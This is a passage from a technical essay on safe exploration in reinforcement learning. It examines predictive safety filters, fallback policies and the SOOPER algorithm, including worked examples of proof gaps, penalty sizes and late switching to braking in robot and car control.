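The predicted states $\mu_i$ start from the measured state and follow the best-guess parameters $\bar\theta$. The bars mark limits that the filter has tightened, because the real states will differ from the predicted ones. At step i, the limits shrink by the share

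$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where ρ < 1 describes how quickly feedback can remove a deviation. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the values in Wabersich and Zeilinger's simulation, the limits shrink by 2% at the first step and 38% at the twentieth. The plan must also avoid places where the model is too uncertain. At every planned step, the set of possible model errors has to fit within a fixed allowance.

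Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε there is an allowance small enough to keep the system within its limits at all times with a chosen probability. The theorem assumes that a backup plan exists at the start and that the sets of possible errors contain the true error at every step with that probability. It does not give the size of the allowance, which they suggest finding by simulating systems drawn from the prior distribution. Such simulations cannot reveal whether the prior leaves out the real system.

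A 2018 simulation tested the filter on a pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. The model began with a little data from around the hanging position, and the terminal set was the region within 30° of that position at low speed. The pendulum reached the top after eight episodes, about 30 seconds in all, without violating the limits. The same learning program violated them when it ran without the filter. However, the run succeeded without the error bounds that the theorem requires, because the filter's bounds extended only one standard deviation either side of the prediction. If the errors in the two state variables were independent and normally distributed, both would lie inside these bounds at only 47% of steps.

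Model predictive shielding is a simpler variant that skips the optimization. It simulates a fixed fallback policy from the next state and checks that the limits hold (*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026). *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) defines the same check with a recoverable set, the states from which the fallback avoids failure and reaches a region where it stays safe. The filter accepts an input if the next state lies in this set.

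The quality of the fallback limits what the explorer may try. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls this an underappreciated problem, because the filter evaluates the exploring policy only through the backup manoeuvre. If a car's fallback can only brake, for example, the filter may block overtaking that the exploring policy would have completed safely by steering.

### When the filter's model is wrong

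In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make the filter fail, since the system may land in a state from which no backup plan exists. They add a second optimization problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back toward states where the filter works. This can limit the damage from a small error, but it cannot make the machine brake harder than its hardware allows.

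Recent experiments with learned models show how much the stated uncertainty matters. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) compares filters that rely on a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens next. The first comparison uses a task policy trained with reinforcement learning.

| Filter | Episodes that failed | Episodes left incomplete | Share of actions filtered |
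|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores model uncertainty | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uses model uncertainty | 20% | 8% | 38% |

An overconfident filter can replace a harmless action with a harmful one. With a second task policy, trained by imitation, 51% of episodes failed when using the filter that ignored uncertainty, compared with 44% when using no filter.

Even a perfect model does not prevent every failure. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) gave a filter an exact simulator and tested it on robot policies that act on camera images and natural-language instructions. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, but in one combination it reached only 63.4%, up from 40.4%. Besides an accurate model, the controller needs a safe alternative to the action it rejects.

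*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes adapting the filter based on the world model's prediction errors. Like the online corrections described earlier, this can help only after an error appears in the data.

### SOOPER: a policy as prior knowledge

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl and colleagues use the fallback policy as their main form of prior knowledge. Their algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), is meant for systems too complex for a filter that solves an optimization problem at every step. It measures safety by a cost c for each step. The cost at step t is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with γ < 1, so later costs count less. The expected total of these discounted costs over an episode must not exceed a budget d.

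The initial set of models, $\mathcal F_0$, can come from a simulator whose gap to reality is bounded, as described at the start. It can also come from recorded data, but then the model is uncertain wherever the data are sparse. The fallback policy $\hat\pi$ must keep within the budget for every model in $\mathcal F_0$. Its designers can train it by raising the cost wherever these models disagree, so that the policy learns to avoid those places.

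After n episodes, the model predicts a mean $\mu_n$ with uncertainty $\sigma_n$. Like SafeOpt, SOOPER keeps only the overlap of all its bounds so far. Finding the worst model that remains would be too slow, so SOOPER follows the mean prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

$$Q_n(x,u)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(x_t,u_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(x_t,u_t)\|\big)\Big].$$

$Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of applying one exploratory input $u$ and then letting the fallback policy choose all later inputs.

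At step t, the exploring policy may act only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau+\gamma^t Q_n(x_t,u_t)<d .$$

Ignoring the discount γ, suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has accumulated a cost of 4. An action with an estimate of 5 is allowed, but one with an estimate of 7 triggers the fallback. In the safety proof, the fallback then keeps control until the episode ends, but the printed algorithm repeats the test at every step. Anyone implementing it therefore has to add the rule that the fallback stays in control.

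### Learning to do better than the fallback

A controller that always hands over to its fallback in time could remain as slow as the fallback. SOOPER therefore trains the exploring policy in episodes simulated with the learned model. Each episode ends as soon as the switching rule would call the fallback. The exploring policy then receives a final reward, which is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have collected from that point on.

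Suppose the fallback would earn 60 from some state by driving slowly around an obstacle, and a faster route would earn 100. If the faster route immediately triggers the switch to the fallback, the exploring policy earns at most 60. It can earn more only by finding a faster route that passes the safety test. It can try unsafe routes in simulation, where no machine is at risk.

A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the policy to collect data that makes the safety test less strict. ActSafe explores first and turns to the task later, whereas SOOPER does both from the start. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's average loss compared with the best safe policy tends to zero if the information to be learned grows slowly enough and the fallback is at least as safe as that policy from every state. If the fallback does not meet this condition, SOOPER can only approach the best policy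 it can reach safely.

In tests with a cart that swings up a pole and with a simulated race car, the exploring policy needed the fallback less and less often. When Wendl and colleagues no longer ended the simulated episodes early, costs stayed high because the policy could not learn that it was triggering the switch to the fallback.

### What the safety theorem assumes

The safety theorem rests on normally distributed noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known norm limit B for the dynamics and a fallback that is safe for all of $\mathcal F_0$. The true dynamics must also lie within the model's bounds in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. The norm limit that engineers cannot calculate therefore returns, because it determines the multiplier β and with it the penalty

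$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_x})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $n_x$ is the number of state variables, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and an upper limit on the kernel.

This penalty can be very large. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, σ = 0.1 and $\bar C$ = 1, λ is 5,940. One step with a model uncertainty of 0.02 then adds 119 to the estimate, although the total cost of an episode cannot exceed 100. The rule would switch to the fallback almost immediately, so a practical λ has to be far smaller than the one used in the proof.

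The proof also has a gap, even when the model is perfect. If we again ignore the discount and set the budget at 10, an exploratory action could lead with equal probability to a bad state, where the fallback will incur a cost of 18, or a good state, where it will incur none. The average is 9, so the rule allows the action. In the bad state, the fallback takes over and the episode's total cost is 18. In the good state, no cost has been incurred yet, so the exploring policy may take an action with a cost of 9.9. The expected total cost is then about 14, which exceeds the budget.

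The proof has separate cases for episodes with and without a switch to the fallback. This leaves a gap, because whether an episode switches depends on chance, and high-cost episodes are more likely to switch. The gap is small if noise hardly affects the next state. A stricter rule would close it by requiring the fallback's expected cost to stay within the budget after every plausible outcome of the noise, but this would allow less exploration.

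### A budget for accidents

Even a correct proof would give a weaker guarantee than the filter's. Wabersich and Zeilinger's theorem concerns the probability that the system stays within its limits at every step, and they note that a bound on expected violations is usually less strict. As with ActSafe, a rare episode may far exceed the budget.

Discounting weakens the limit further. If a crash costs 1 and γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the discounted total. A policy that always crashed at that step would meet a budget of 0.01. Wendl and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by measuring undiscounted costs.

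An engineer can set a strict budget for short tasks. If costs are not discounted and every crash costs at least 1, an expected cost of at most 0.01 means that at most 1% of episodes contain a crash. But the exploring policy may then act only once the pessimistic cost estimate falls below 0.01, which requires a very accurate model.

### What the experiments found

The practical version of SOOPER replaces the GP with an ensemble of neural networks and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

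| Test | Where the fallback came from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated robot tasks | simulators with different physics | average cost within budget in all five |
| Swinging up a pole from camera images | a simulator with different physics | the only method compared that kept within budget |
| Steering a point robot around hazards | 2 million recorded steps | within budget, with higher reward than the other methods |
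| Real race car, 60 decisions per second | a physics simulator | reward roughly doubled, within budget |
| Real race car | 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes | reward improved, within budget |

The race car is the most informative of the five simulated tasks. Its fallback policy was trained in a model with no interaction between tyres and ground, then tested on a car with realistic tyres. Adjusting the training model's parameters could not have made it correct, but the fallback was cautious enough to work. A policy can therefore work even when its training model has an omission that would invalidate the model's bounds.

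SOOPER also stayed within budget when random disturbances changed each action by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, although the fallbacks had trained without such disturbances. In another test, SOOPER ran separately from three fallbacks with different degrees of caution, and all three runs were safe and ended with similar performance. But Wendl and colleagues had made each fallback pessimistic enough to account for the gap between its training and reality, so the test does not show what happens when a fallback is unsafe.

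The experiment that came closest to testing overconfidence varied λ on the cart-pole task. Larger values kept the cost within budget more reliably, but smaller values improved performance. An engineer who tunes λ for performance therefore has the same incentive to be overconfident as one who tunes β in SafeOpt.

In these tests, "within budget" means that the average cost was within budget. Each cost estimate in simulation was usually an average over 128 episodes, and the real car's results are averages over five runs. The simulated car's cost for hitting an obstacle is its kinetic energy, so a gentle bump adds little cost. The results are good evidence that SOOPER controls average cost, but they do not show that every episode was free of accidents.

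### When the switch comes too late

Even a perfectly reliable fallback can fail if it takes over too late. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, and the fallback is to brake as hard as possible. The prior puts the braking deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s², but on this road it is 5 m/s². At 6 m/s², the car would need 33 metres to stop, so the controller lets the exploring policy continue until the wall is 33 metres away. The car actually needs 40 metres, so it hits the wall at about 8 metres per second. The first moments of braking reveal the true deceleration, but by then no better action is available.

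Past experience may not have revealed the problem. A thousand gentle stops at 2 m/s² show that the brakes work, but not how hard the car can brake on this road. Always braking 60 metres from the wall would have been safe without an accurate estimate of that limit, but it would also have kept the car from exploring any closer.

SOOPER faces the same difficulty in its first episode. If $\sigma_0$ is too small, $Q_0$ is too low and the exploring policy keeps control for too long. The penalty cannot help where all the networks in the ensemble agree on a wrong prediction. *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a safety filter needs, including corrective actions that are still possible and up-to-date state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds. It also warns that slow perception can invalidate a guarantee. At 20 metres per second, a 0.2-second delay uses up 4 metres of braking distance.

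### Is a policy easier to verify than a model?

A model must be right for every state and input that the controller might consider. A fallback policy chooses inputs by a fixed rule, so an engineer only needs to know where those inputs lead, and can find out by running it. By the earlier calculation, 299 independent runs without a violation give 95% confidence that the fallback fails in at most 1% of such runs. A model is harder to confirm this way. *Physical AI* points out that small tracking errors do not prove that a model is valid.

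The test runs are evidence of the fallback's safety only if they start from the kind of state in which the exploring policy will hand over control, and normal operation may rarely reach such states. The simplest fallbacks are the easiest to test, but the exploring policy may learn little from them. When Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a navigation task, a hand-written braking rule kept the robot within budget, but the exploring policy learned more slowly than with a fallback trained to reach the original, larger goal.

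A tested fallback can greatly reduce what the model has to predict. In the earlier example, the unstable system $x'=ax+u$ had |u| ≤ 0.1 and a true a of 1.2, but the prior put a at no more than 1.1. The controller used this prior to plan a push and a return over several steps, and it lost control of the system. If tests have shown that full braking works from every state with |x| ≤ 0.45, and the controller explores only when the model predicts that the next state will stay in this range, the model has to predict just one step. Its error is at most 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so |x| never exceeds 0.495, and full braking works whenever |x| is below 0.5.

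The prior is as wrong as before, but the margin around the tested region is wide enough to cover the error. If the controller instead used the whole range up to 0.5, with no margin, a push from 0.36 would be predicted to land at 0.496 but would actually land at 0.532, from which the system cannot return.

The fallback provides this protection only while exploration stays inside the tested region. To enlarge that region, the engineer must either use the model's predictions or test the fallback from a state just outside the region, which is itself an exploratory action.
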